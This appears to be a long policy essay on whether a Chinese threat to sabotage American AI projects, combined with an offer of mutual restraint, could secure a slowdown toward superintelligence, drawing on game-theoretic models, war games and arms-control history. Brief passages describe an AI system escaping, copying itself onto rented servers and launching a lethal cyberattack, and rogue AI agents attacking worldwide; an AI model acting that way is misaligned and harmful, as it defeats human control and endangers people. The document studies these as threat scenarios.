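In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of what was at stake, China would fight to prevent a shift in power of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift would be large enough to justify it, so starting a nuclear war to stop an American superintelligence would make no sense. Sabotage might destroy far less. If it destroyed 5 percent, a shift of just over 5 points would be enough to justify it. The model fits sabotage only loosely, because it assumes that fighting settles the dispute for good, and sabotage would probably only delay the American project.

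A mutual slowdown addresses the commitment problem more directly than an American promise of good behaviour could. It would prevent the shift in power that makes such a promise worthless, so China would not have to trust a United States that already had superintelligence. A freeze would address the problem better than a common ceiling, because China would still be catching up under a ceiling. If only the United States slowed down, power would shift towards China, and the United States would have to rely on Chinese promises.

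*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) helps explain why assurances matter so much here. In their model, threats help a state get better terms in many disputes. Assurances are necessary only when the two sides would otherwise go to war, either because power is shifting or because neither side puts much value on a compromise. A race to superintelligence could meet both conditions. The leader's advantage might grow very quickly, and governments that expect the winner to take everything may see little value in compromise.

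### Would a country willing to attack also hold back?

Delaney infers that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on itself. The inference is strong if China fears loss of control over AI, because such a government would gain little by stopping American companies and then building the same dangerous system itself. It would also be less tempted to cheat.

If China feared domination, it could sabotage US AI development while racing to catch up. Delaney counts the attacks as effective if they delay the United States by six months, about as long as China's lag. If China kept building during the delay, it could catch up or come close, although this would take longer if it depended as heavily on American ideas as it does in Gan's model. Delaney also notes that defending data centres against attack could delay the United States long enough for China to catch up.

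Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it cannot compete in AI. For the same reason, Russia has very little frontier development to give up, so it could be quite willing to sabotage American AI and still have almost nothing to offer in return for a slowdown.

China can offer restraint, and it might do so even if it would rather keep building. In the worked example, a threat that Washington considers 30 percent likely achieves nothing by itself, but it is enough when China also promises to hold back and Washington trusts the promise. A Chinese government that understood this would accept limits in exchange for an American slowdown. Delaney's conclusion could therefore be right even if China's only motive for sabotage was fear of American power.

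But such a promise would be harder to rely on. China would be tempted to break it whenever it could do so undetected, and would try to give up as little as possible. It might accept only parity, which is close to what supporters of MAIM want in the long run. As Delaney summarizes their position, the safest likely path is for the United States and China to improve their AI slowly together, with each still able to sabotage the other.

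The United States would lose its lead under parity. If Washington therefore valued parity at 30 instead of 50, it would accept only if sabotage were more than 37.5 percent likely, three times the level needed for a mutual slowdown.

China might also neither threaten nor offer anything. Delaney notes that if China expects to stay close behind, or to steal the leading American models, it has no need to attack. It would also have little reason to restrain itself. China is most likely to combine a threat with an offer when it expects to fall far behind.

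China's actions could reveal more about its motives than a promise would. Fearon argues that a signal of resolve is informative only if a less determined state would be reluctant to send it. The same reasoning applies to restraint. Any government can promise to slow down, but one that planned to keep racing would be reluctant to stop a large training run or let foreign inspectors into its data centres before the United States had done anything. If China took such steps while threatening sabotage, Washington would have more reason to believe that China wanted both countries to stop.

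### A deal that mostly restricts the United States

A threat could also lead to an agreement that demands very little of China. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as part of a scenario they consider plausible but not necessarily the most likely. In their scenario, an American company working with the US government builds an AI system in early 2026 that can do almost any remote job. The United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and no other country manages to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to start an intelligence explosion, and threatens war if they continue.

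To avoid a war that could become nuclear, the two governments reach a mostly one-sided agreement. China checks that American AI development is moving slowly, while the United States checks China much less because China has so little compute. The United States might also give China access to its previous generation of models, or a share of its economic gains.

Scher and Thiergart also tell a story with a more balanced outcome. Both governments have launched national AI projects when an AI system escapes, copies itself onto rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Both would like to stop, but each worries that the other will continue, so they agree to limit the size of new training runs and check each other's compliance. Both countries fear loss of control in this story, whereas in the one-sided story China fears an American advantage and wants the United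 States to slow down.

The United States might accept the one-sided deal if China was too weak to exploit it. Suppose China had so little compute that slowing down alone was worth 40 to the United States instead of 10. The threat would then be enough to make the United States slow down, even without an offer, once sabotage was more than 25 percent likely. China in 2026 only partly fits this example. Its companies own even less of the world's AI compute than the example implies, but its best models are only months behind, so it could gain a great deal from an American pause.

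A deal could be fair even if the United States faced more inspections than China. American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese companies, so even identical limits would probably mean more inspections of American data centres. The United States would have more reason to object if the limits applied only to American companies.

The United States would also have to worry about what China would demand next. Cebul and colleagues argue that states resist threats when they expect compliance to bring further demands. Under a one-sided agreement, China could ask for an even slower pace or for access to newer models without giving up anything. If the limits applied to both countries, China would have to accept any tighter limit it asked for.

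## Would the US believe the threat, and could it backfire?

With the invented payoffs used above, the United States prefers a reliable mutual slowdown to racing if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 12.5 percent. Critics of MAIM give several reasons why Washington might put the chance lower. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to many of these critics, but it defends sabotage as a way to stop a dangerous project. If China wanted a trade, Washington would also have to know who was threatening it, what to stop, and what it would get for stopping.

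### Could China tell when to act?

To sabotage an American project before it succeeds, China has to know how close the project is to succeeding. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that compute, chips and data centres, the easiest things to watch, can mislead. A country that stockpiles chips might be racing to superintelligence or only building a national cloud service. A better algorithm can also bring rapid progress without any new construction. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials this way in January 2025 with its R1 model.

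Even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that the United States is making a bid for dominance. Chinese intelligence detects 90 percent of real bids, but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. Only 32 percent of alarms would be correct, so if China attacked after every alarm, it would attack about two harmless projects for every dangerous one. If the false alarm rate fell to 1 percent, 83 percent of alarms would be correct.

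Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unregulated race, but it gives Washington no reason to think that China would act at the right moment. Arnold himself gives one when he says that American companies protect their secrets so badly that China can probably spy on the US more easily than the US can spy on China.

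Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will lead governments to accept inspections, which would reduce the errors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds this circular, because China cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it would need a credible threat to get the inspections. China could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, but MIRI expects states to resist such blackmail. Offering restraint would also avoid the circularity, because China could open its own data centres in return for access to American ones.

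### Where would China draw the line?

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the United States could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack, which they call a "salami slicing problem."

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which a state could react, and that AI's contribution to research will grow smoothly until then. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, likewise warns that AGI's arrival may be neither distinct nor observable.

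Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it by talking.

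The comparison only partly works. Everyone would recognise a national blackout, and a rival can avoid causing one without knowing exactly where the line is. But American companies are already doing the research that worries China, so they would have to know which parts to stop. Vagueness would matter less if China accepted the same limit for its own companies, since it would then have a reason not to interpret the limit too broadly.

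MIRI suggests drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Both are easier to observe than research progress. But such a limit would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. It would also affect the United States first, because American companies own most of the compute. Washington might suspect that China had chosen the limit for that reason.

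### Would sabotage do enough damage?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, argued in an early critique of MAIM that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or put military projects underground.

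Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more fragile than this. The largest data centres produce so much heat that developers cannot easily bury them, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take money and time away from research. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller agrees that protection would take money and time, and notes that an attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected. But he thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple. AI's growing ability to hack computer systems probably makes a threat of sabotage more believable, although it helps defenders too.

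The threat of sabotage might not deter a country even if the sabotage would succeed. Rehman and his co-authors point out that a country loses about as much by halting its AI programme as it would if a rival destroyed it. The threat therefore gives the country little reason to stop voluntarily.

This objection is strong against a threat on its own, but weaker if China also offers to slow down. In the earlier example, undisturbed racing was worth 60 to the United States, a mutual slowdown 50 and slowing down alone 10. The table shows how likely sabotage must be before the United States prefers each alternative to racing, assuming China keeps its word.

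| What sabotage does | Value to the US | To slow down alone | To accept a mutual slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages more than the AI programme | −20 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Is no worse than slowing down alone | 10 | Never enough | 20% |
| Causes a short delay | 30 | Never enough | 33% |

If sabotage is no worse for the United States than stopping alone, it has no reason to stop alone, even if it is certain of an attack. It would still accept a mutual slowdown if sabotage were more than 20 percent likely, because slowing down together is much better for it than having its projects wrecked. Hardening the data centres would reduce both the chance that sabotage succeeds and the damage it does, and with enough hardening the United States could turn down the offer.

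Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection. If it hardened its facilities and refused to negotiate, they say, that would confirm its hostile intentions, and other states could consider "sober next steps". But this doesn't solve the problem, because once sabotage no longer works, the remaining threat is war.

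### Would China want to carry it out?

Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI. They might let the United States get to AGI first, expecting to copy the results and put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company.

According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking find that China sees the competition as gradual and does not expect a sudden strategic defeat. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. MIRI asked in 2025 why governments were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's projects. Governments may not yet have believed that the projects would give anyone decisive power.

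Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a few months' lead could become decisive once a country automated its research. They assume that Chinese analysts understand this as well as American analysts do. They also note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

They are probably right about the preparations, but Xi would have to decide whether to use them. He has shown little sign that he expects an American superintelligence to leave China powerless. Washington has less reason to believe a threat if its own analysts think Beijing is content to follow.

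A reader of Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing a model is a kind of sabotage, because it removes the leader's advantage. Theft would also carry less risk than attacking a data centre.

China's leaders could become more willing to attack if AI began to improve much faster. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine when beliefs about powerful AI could tempt a state into war. The newsletter Import AI, discussing RAND's work on this question, says that an AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It also describes an awkward choice for government advisers, because explaining how powerful AI could become may help leaders prepare for it but may also make them more willing to attack. The beliefs that would make a Chinese threat credible would also make a crisis dangerous.

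### Could sabotage lead to war?

In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If the US government thinks so too, it will treat the threat as a bluff.

Mueller is sure that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, although nobody knows in advance where the limit is. China's most believable threats are therefore the ones that would do the least damage. Equal retaliation might not deter such attacks, since a country losing the race may be happy to see both AI programmes damaged. The United States would then have to threaten something worse, and the dispute could spread beyond AI.

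China could reduce the risk by hiding its role. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works whether or not the victim can identify the attacker, because the aim is to disable a project, not to punish anyone. But secrecy is a serious handicap if China wants a trade. If American engineers blame a failed training run on a software fault, the US government is under no pressure to negotiate. If they suspect sabotage but can't tell who did it, the government doesn't know whom to negotiate with.

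Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that attitudes to sabotage will change as governments understand this. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted nuclear deterrence after they saw what nuclear weapons did to two cities. There has been no comparable demonstration of the danger of superintelligence, and at present most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage.

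Root's simplest game ended in mutual sabotage. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds the possibility of pre-emptive strikes or of sudden "wonder weapons" that AGI might enable. It also becomes less stable when the two countries play repeatedly, although repetition often helps players cooperate in other games.

### What happens in war games

War games give some evidence that a state falling behind in AI might use force. In Intelligence Rising, players play governments and other leading actors in an AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers found that governments in the game that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI.

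The exercises offer less encouraging evidence about what force can achieve. In the tabletop games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other in secret, and both continue developing AI more slowly. MIRI's author had not yet seen a game in which hacking, espionage or even military strikes halted AI development, but warns that the sample is small. Mutual sabotage would slow development unreliably, and both governments would be too suspicious to share safety research.

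In another exercise, RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that, above all, they needed to establish who was responsible before they could organise an international response. A real president might also struggle to establish who was behind an act of sabotage, partly because an uncontrolled AI system could have caused it.

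Players in war games do not risk their own cities, so the games may make using force seem easier than it is. A more direct test of the trade would give some American teams only a Chinese threat, give others the same threat plus a Chinese offer to slow down, and compare how many in each group agree to talk.

### How a threat could backfire

Any American president who slowed down after a Chinese threat would face accusations of surrender. Wildeford and Delaney think critics could portray negotiations as weakness and giving in to blackmail, which might prevent a settlement in America's interest. They add that fear of war could instead push the country into a bad deal.

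People already make those accusations without any threat. Trump has called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China. The Washington Examiner opinion article *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* argues that if Texas or Virginia doesn't build a server farm, China gets to build it first. It also attacks Senator Bernie Sanders for discussing AI's dangers alongside two academics it links to the Chinese Communist Party. A public ultimatum from Beijing would make such charges much harder to answer and would help people who want to race for other reasons. They have an audience in both parties. Transformer recalls that reporters who interviewed President Biden's top officials about AI found that every conversation came back to China.

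A threat would also encourage secrecy. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the US promises massive retaliation, protects AI facilities and makes it hard for China to judge its progress. Arnold adds that one or both countries might spread disinformation to make their progress look slower than it is. If the two governments later wanted a deal, inspectors would have to find data centres that their owners had spent years hiding.

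Some protective measures do less harm than others. Mueller recommends spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers, because neither threatens China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make this kind of resilience the centre of American policy, so that the country could withstand an attack without either winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr goes further and proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, so he relies most on resilience. He also expects superintelligence to arrive slowly and unevenly, leaving no single moment at which one country could dominate. That expectation is less likely to hold if AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei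 thinks. Mazarr would also hide and disperse AI facilities, which would make a later slowdown harder to verify.

If both governments trusted the promises Mazarr proposes, the offer would no longer carry a threat. In the worked example, an American government that prefers to race undisturbed would then refuse to slow down. A government that feared losing control of AI could accept the offer without having to explain why it had given in to Beijing.

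### Can gradual pressure avoid this?

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with small disruptions and increase them only if the rival carries on. MIRI agrees that this gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker show determination without starting a war. Each step leaves time to negotiate, but it also gives the rival time to repair the damage and strengthen its defences, so the threat may weaken as talks go on.

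If the pressure stayed private, a president could present the slowdown as his own safety decision. This is more plausible than it would have been in 2025, because the Trump administration has since delayed a model's release on security grounds and OpenAI has paused training after an accident of its own. After another such incident, Washington could announce a pause to protect American networks and Beijing could announce one to keep AI under human control, without either having to mention sabotage.

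But the president could not arrange this alone. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts can hear challenges. The president would have to win their cooperation while hiding one of his main reasons, and if that reason leaked, he would again be accused of surrender.

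China might do better to make the offer openly without stating the threat. American officials presumably know that Chinese agencies could try to disrupt AI projects, just as American agencies could. An unspoken threat shows less determination than an explicit one, but it gives opponents of a deal much less to quote.

### If the US made the threat

The United States could also use sabotage to slow China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a Plan A in which the two governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its Plan B is for the United States to hold China back unilaterally by attacking data centres and chip factories, with military strikes if necessary, even though this could destroy the relations that Plan A depends on. CNAS urges Washington to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the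 technology if China develops it first, but it does not recommend attacks.

China has far less compute than the United States, so each data centre it lost would matter more. Slowing China would also let the United States pause for longer without China's agreement. Under the formula used earlier, a leader six months ahead could pause for about twelve months if the follower gets 80 percent of its progress by copying. If sabotage halved the follower's own research without affecting the copying, the pause could last about 16.5 months. For a two-year pause, sabotage would have to cut that research by about 83 percent and keep it at that level.

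A campaign that severe would be hard to sustain against a nuclear power. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can respond to coercion over vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war, whatever advantages AGI gives its rival. China could also attack American data centres in return.

American sabotage might make a freeze more attractive to Beijing by convincing Chinese leaders that they could not win. It would also confirm their strongest fear, that the United States wants to keep China down. Beijing has already rejected a proposal that combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, and attacks on Chinese territory would provoke it far more. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that even the present American approach risks conflict and undermines work on shared safety rules.

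China's incentive to stop would depend heavily on whether the United States had slowed down first. If the United States sabotaged China's AI work while racing ahead, China would gain nothing by stopping, because it would face American superintelligence either way. If the United States had already slowed its own companies and promised to end the sabotage once China did the same, stopping would protect China from attack and halt the American advance. China would still have to trust a government that had just been attacking it.

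## What happened when rivals traded restraint before?

No government has yet stopped developing frontier AI in exchange for a rival stopping too. But the United States has at least twice led an arms race and had to decide whether to stop if its rivals would. It agreed to limit battleships in 1922, and around 1970 it avoided a ban on missiles with several warheads. In other cases, both sides worried about the same technology, nobody could check for cheating, or a state attacked its rival's programme instead of bargaining.

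### Why Japan accepted fewer battleships

In 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. Britain had the strongest fleet. Japan put the strength of the British, American and Japanese navies at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. But the United States had the money and shipyards to overtake Britain and leave Japan far behind.

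Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, invited the other naval powers to Washington. He proposed that they build no battleships for ten years, scrap the ones under construction, and fix American, British and Japanese tonnage at a ratio of 10:10:6. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes President Harding's plan to talk "sweetly and patiently" first and to threaten an arms race if that failed.

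The Japanese navy thought it needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy had calculated much the same, so the American delegates insisted on 60 percent. Japanese naval officials told their delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, that 70 percent was "absolutely mandatory", but they also told him Japan would face a building race it could not win if the conference failed. Katō accepted 60 percent. In return, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to fortify their Pacific islands any further, which made it harder for the US to fight near Japan.

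Harding's threat was easier to combine with a promise of restraint than a threat of sabotage would be. He threatened only to keep building ships, so the United States could remove the threat by stopping construction as it had promised. China, by contrast, would still be able to hack American data centres after stopping its own AI development.

The threat was also partly a bluff, since Congress wanted to spend less on the navy. Costlow argues that all three governments had already decided to cut back. Britain was budgeting on the assumption that it would fight no major war for ten years, and Katō privately wanted to scrap Japan's building programme because the country could not afford it.

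Japan's decision to sign supports the idea that a country that is behind and expects to lose a race may prefer a freeze, whatever it thinks of the technology. Japan signed without coming to trust the United States. During the talks, it changed its official description of the US from a "hypothetical" enemy to an "inevitable" one.

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Frank Kellogg, a later secretary of state, insisted in 1926 that arms limits must depend on "the good faith of nations" (American Foreign Relations, *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the World Wars*). Good faith mattered less for battleships than it would for AI, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide.

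The three navies moved much of their competition to cruisers, whose numbers were not limited until a second treaty in 1930. By 1934, expansionists dominated Japanese policy, and the navy's leaders believed that without limits they could build a fleet strong enough to dominate China and Southeast Asia. Japan demanded equality, Britain and the United States refused, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936. A follower that accepts a freeze because it expects to lose the race may abandon it once it thinks it can win.

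Costlow, who writes for an institute sceptical of arms control, thinks the naval treaty helped cause the Pacific war. Congress built fewer ships than the treaty allowed, partly because it expected further cuts, and by 1941 Japanese planners saw a chance to strike before the Americans caught up. But Congress had chosen to stay below the limits, which had expired almost five years before Pearl Harbor. They lasted nearly fifteen years, longer than the ten-year delay to superintelligence that the AI Futures Project recommends.

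### The warheads Nixon wouldn't trade

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several nuclear warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States first tested one in August 1968, years before the Soviet Union had anything comparable.

In 1969 Gerard Smith, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was about to lead the American team in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. He proposed that both countries "stop where we are". The United States would give up its lead in MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets. The Soviet Union, which was building hundreds of missiles a year, would stop building new ones. Neither country would build missile defences.

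The proposal had to be adopted before either country had tested MIRVs enough to rely on them. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, so each country could see whether the other was still testing. Once the testing was done, only inspectors could tell how many warheads a missile carried, and the Soviet Union refused to admit them.

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American archives to show that President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, did not want a ban on MIRVs. They hoped these weapons would restore the superiority the United States was losing in missile numbers. Nixon forbade Smith to make his proposal.

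The Senate then passed a resolution, by 72 votes to 6, calling for both countries to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. In April 1970 the White House responded with an offer designed to fail. Both countries would stop testing and deploying MIRVs but could keep producing them, and inspectors would have to visit Soviet missile sites. The United States had almost finished testing, so it would have kept its knowledge while the Soviet Union could never have caught up. Soviet negotiators instead proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and excluded inspectors.

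Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a test ban without inspectors. But the United States finished testing that summer, and after that the Soviet Union had little to gain from a ban.

An offer of mutual restraint can therefore be insincere even when it is detailed and official. If the US proposed a freeze on new AI training runs, with inspectors in Chinese data centres and an exemption for models already in training, the proposal would look much like the offer of April 1970.

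SALT I, signed in May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit MIRVs. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) describes these terms as an advantage, because the deal would interrupt Soviet programmes without affecting American ones. Kissinger assured senators that the United States would stay ahead in warheads throughout the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

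Soviet forces began to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year. In 1972, Kissinger's deputy had counted 5,900 warheads on the missiles that SALT I allowed the United States, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. At 500 a year, the Soviet Union could have closed that gap in less than five years if the American total had stayed the same, but both arsenals kept growing. According to an official US Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred of the new Soviet missiles could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

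In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, doubts that Kissinger was being candid, and argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that everyone involved knew what would follow. Smith's agency had warned in 1969 that 400 large Soviet missiles might one day carry 3,200 accurate warheads.

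Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, defended the decision, writing that MIRVs were the only affordable answer to the Soviet build-up while Congress was hostile to military spending. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, thought the refusal to ban MIRVs had damaged American security, but doubted that Nixon could have both imposed a ban on the Pentagon and persuaded the Soviet Union to accept it. Kieninger agrees that nobody knows whether Moscow would have taken Smith's deal.

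Even so, the United States could have offered the most in 1969, when it had MIRVs and the Soviet Union did not. Nearly six years passed between the first American test and the first Soviet deployment. The American lead in AI is closer to six months, so a US government that wants to trade its lead for Chinese restraint has much less time to decide.

### A shared interest in weak defences

The same negotiations produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Neither country clearly led, because the Soviet Union had built the first working system, around Moscow, while the United States had more advanced technology.

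Each country's missile defences pushed the other to build more missiles. The United States had developed MIRVs (missiles with several separately targeted warheads) largely to get past the defences around Moscow. A country that could stop most incoming missiles might also be tempted to strike first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Kissinger telling Congress that limits on defences would reduce "the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems."

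Soviet leaders had not always favoured limits on missile defences. When President Johnson suggested them in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, answered that defences saved lives. Three years later, Soviet negotiators quickly accepted an American proposal to limit each country to defending its capital, then offered a separate treaty on defences alone. Kissinger refused because he wanted limits on Soviet offensive missiles in exchange. Beijing's view of the risk of losing control of AI could change as quickly, though the Soviet Union also had a financial reason to change its mind.

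Nixon was building a defence system called Safeguard, which his officials valued partly as a bargaining chip. It was a weak threat because the programme had survived a 1969 Senate vote by the narrowest possible margin. According to the 1972 briefing notes, the administration could not get the full system through Congress "under any circumstances."

The final treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, as TheCollector's *How the Cold War Superpowers Tried to Reduce the Threat* explains. The two governments cut this to one site each in 1974. They checked compliance mainly by satellite, which worked because a missile defence needs large radars that are difficult to hide. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation six years later. The treaty remained in force despite this until 2002, when the United States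 withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers, a danger that limits on Russia did not reduce.

The ABM Treaty is the best precedent for a deal based on a danger that both sides recognise. But it did not stop the arms race; Krepon finds that MIRVs kept both arsenals growing. Similarly, if the United States and China banned AI systems that rewrite themselves, they might only compete harder on other AI systems.

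### A ban that nobody could check

In November 1969, Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. He announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. His advisers had told him that biological weapons were of little extra use to a country that already had nuclear weapons, and that American research might help poorer states acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

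The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and banned the weapons worldwide, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

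Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's claim that the United States had stopped its programme. They assumed that the Americans were hiding one too. Without inspections, the United States had no way to prove that it had stopped, and the Soviet Union could easily hide the programme it was still running.

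Nixon's example is a warning for proposals that the United States should slow its AI companies first and then invite China to follow. Other countries did follow Nixon, at least on paper, but the Soviet Union cheated for about two decades. The United States could tolerate this because its nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack. It might not be able to tolerate even one year of secret work on superintelligence.

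### What sabotage and bombing achieved

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Israel offered Iraq nothing in exchange for stopping, and did not intend to limit its own nuclear programme.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack had mixed effects. Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started one in secret. Iraq could no longer use plutonium and had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder. But ten years later it was close to being able to build a weapon.

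International inspectors had been visiting Osirak, and they kept visiting Iraq's declared sites without finding the secret programme. They uncovered it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much greater powers. Force did bring concessions then, but only after a military defeat. Neither the United States nor China could inflict such a defeat on the other without risking nuclear war.

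The best-known case of cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built it, though neither has admitted it. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000, more than twice as many as before the attack. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that Stuxnet shows that cyberattacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. If he is right, that is discouraging for a country that is behind in AI and wants to stop the leader.

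Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, agreed to keep only a small stock of low-enriched uranium, and let inspectors monitor its work closely. In return, the United States, Europe and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions. The governments negotiating with Iran also dropped their demand that it stop enriching uranium altogether. The sanctions gave Iran a clearer reason to sign than Stuxnet did, because those governments could offer to lift them, though defenders of Stuxnet can argue that it bought time for the sanctions to work.

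In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran waited a year before exceeding the deal's limits. In April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The withdrawal is an example of what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, since Iran had complied and was punished anyway.

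Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that nuclear facilities came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what happened to it.

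The bombing also prevented an inspection. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the attacks began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying, seventeen months later, that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

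The second war did lead Iran to sign a memorandum with the United States, agreed in June 2026. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Each country also promised not to attack or threaten the other, according to Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026).

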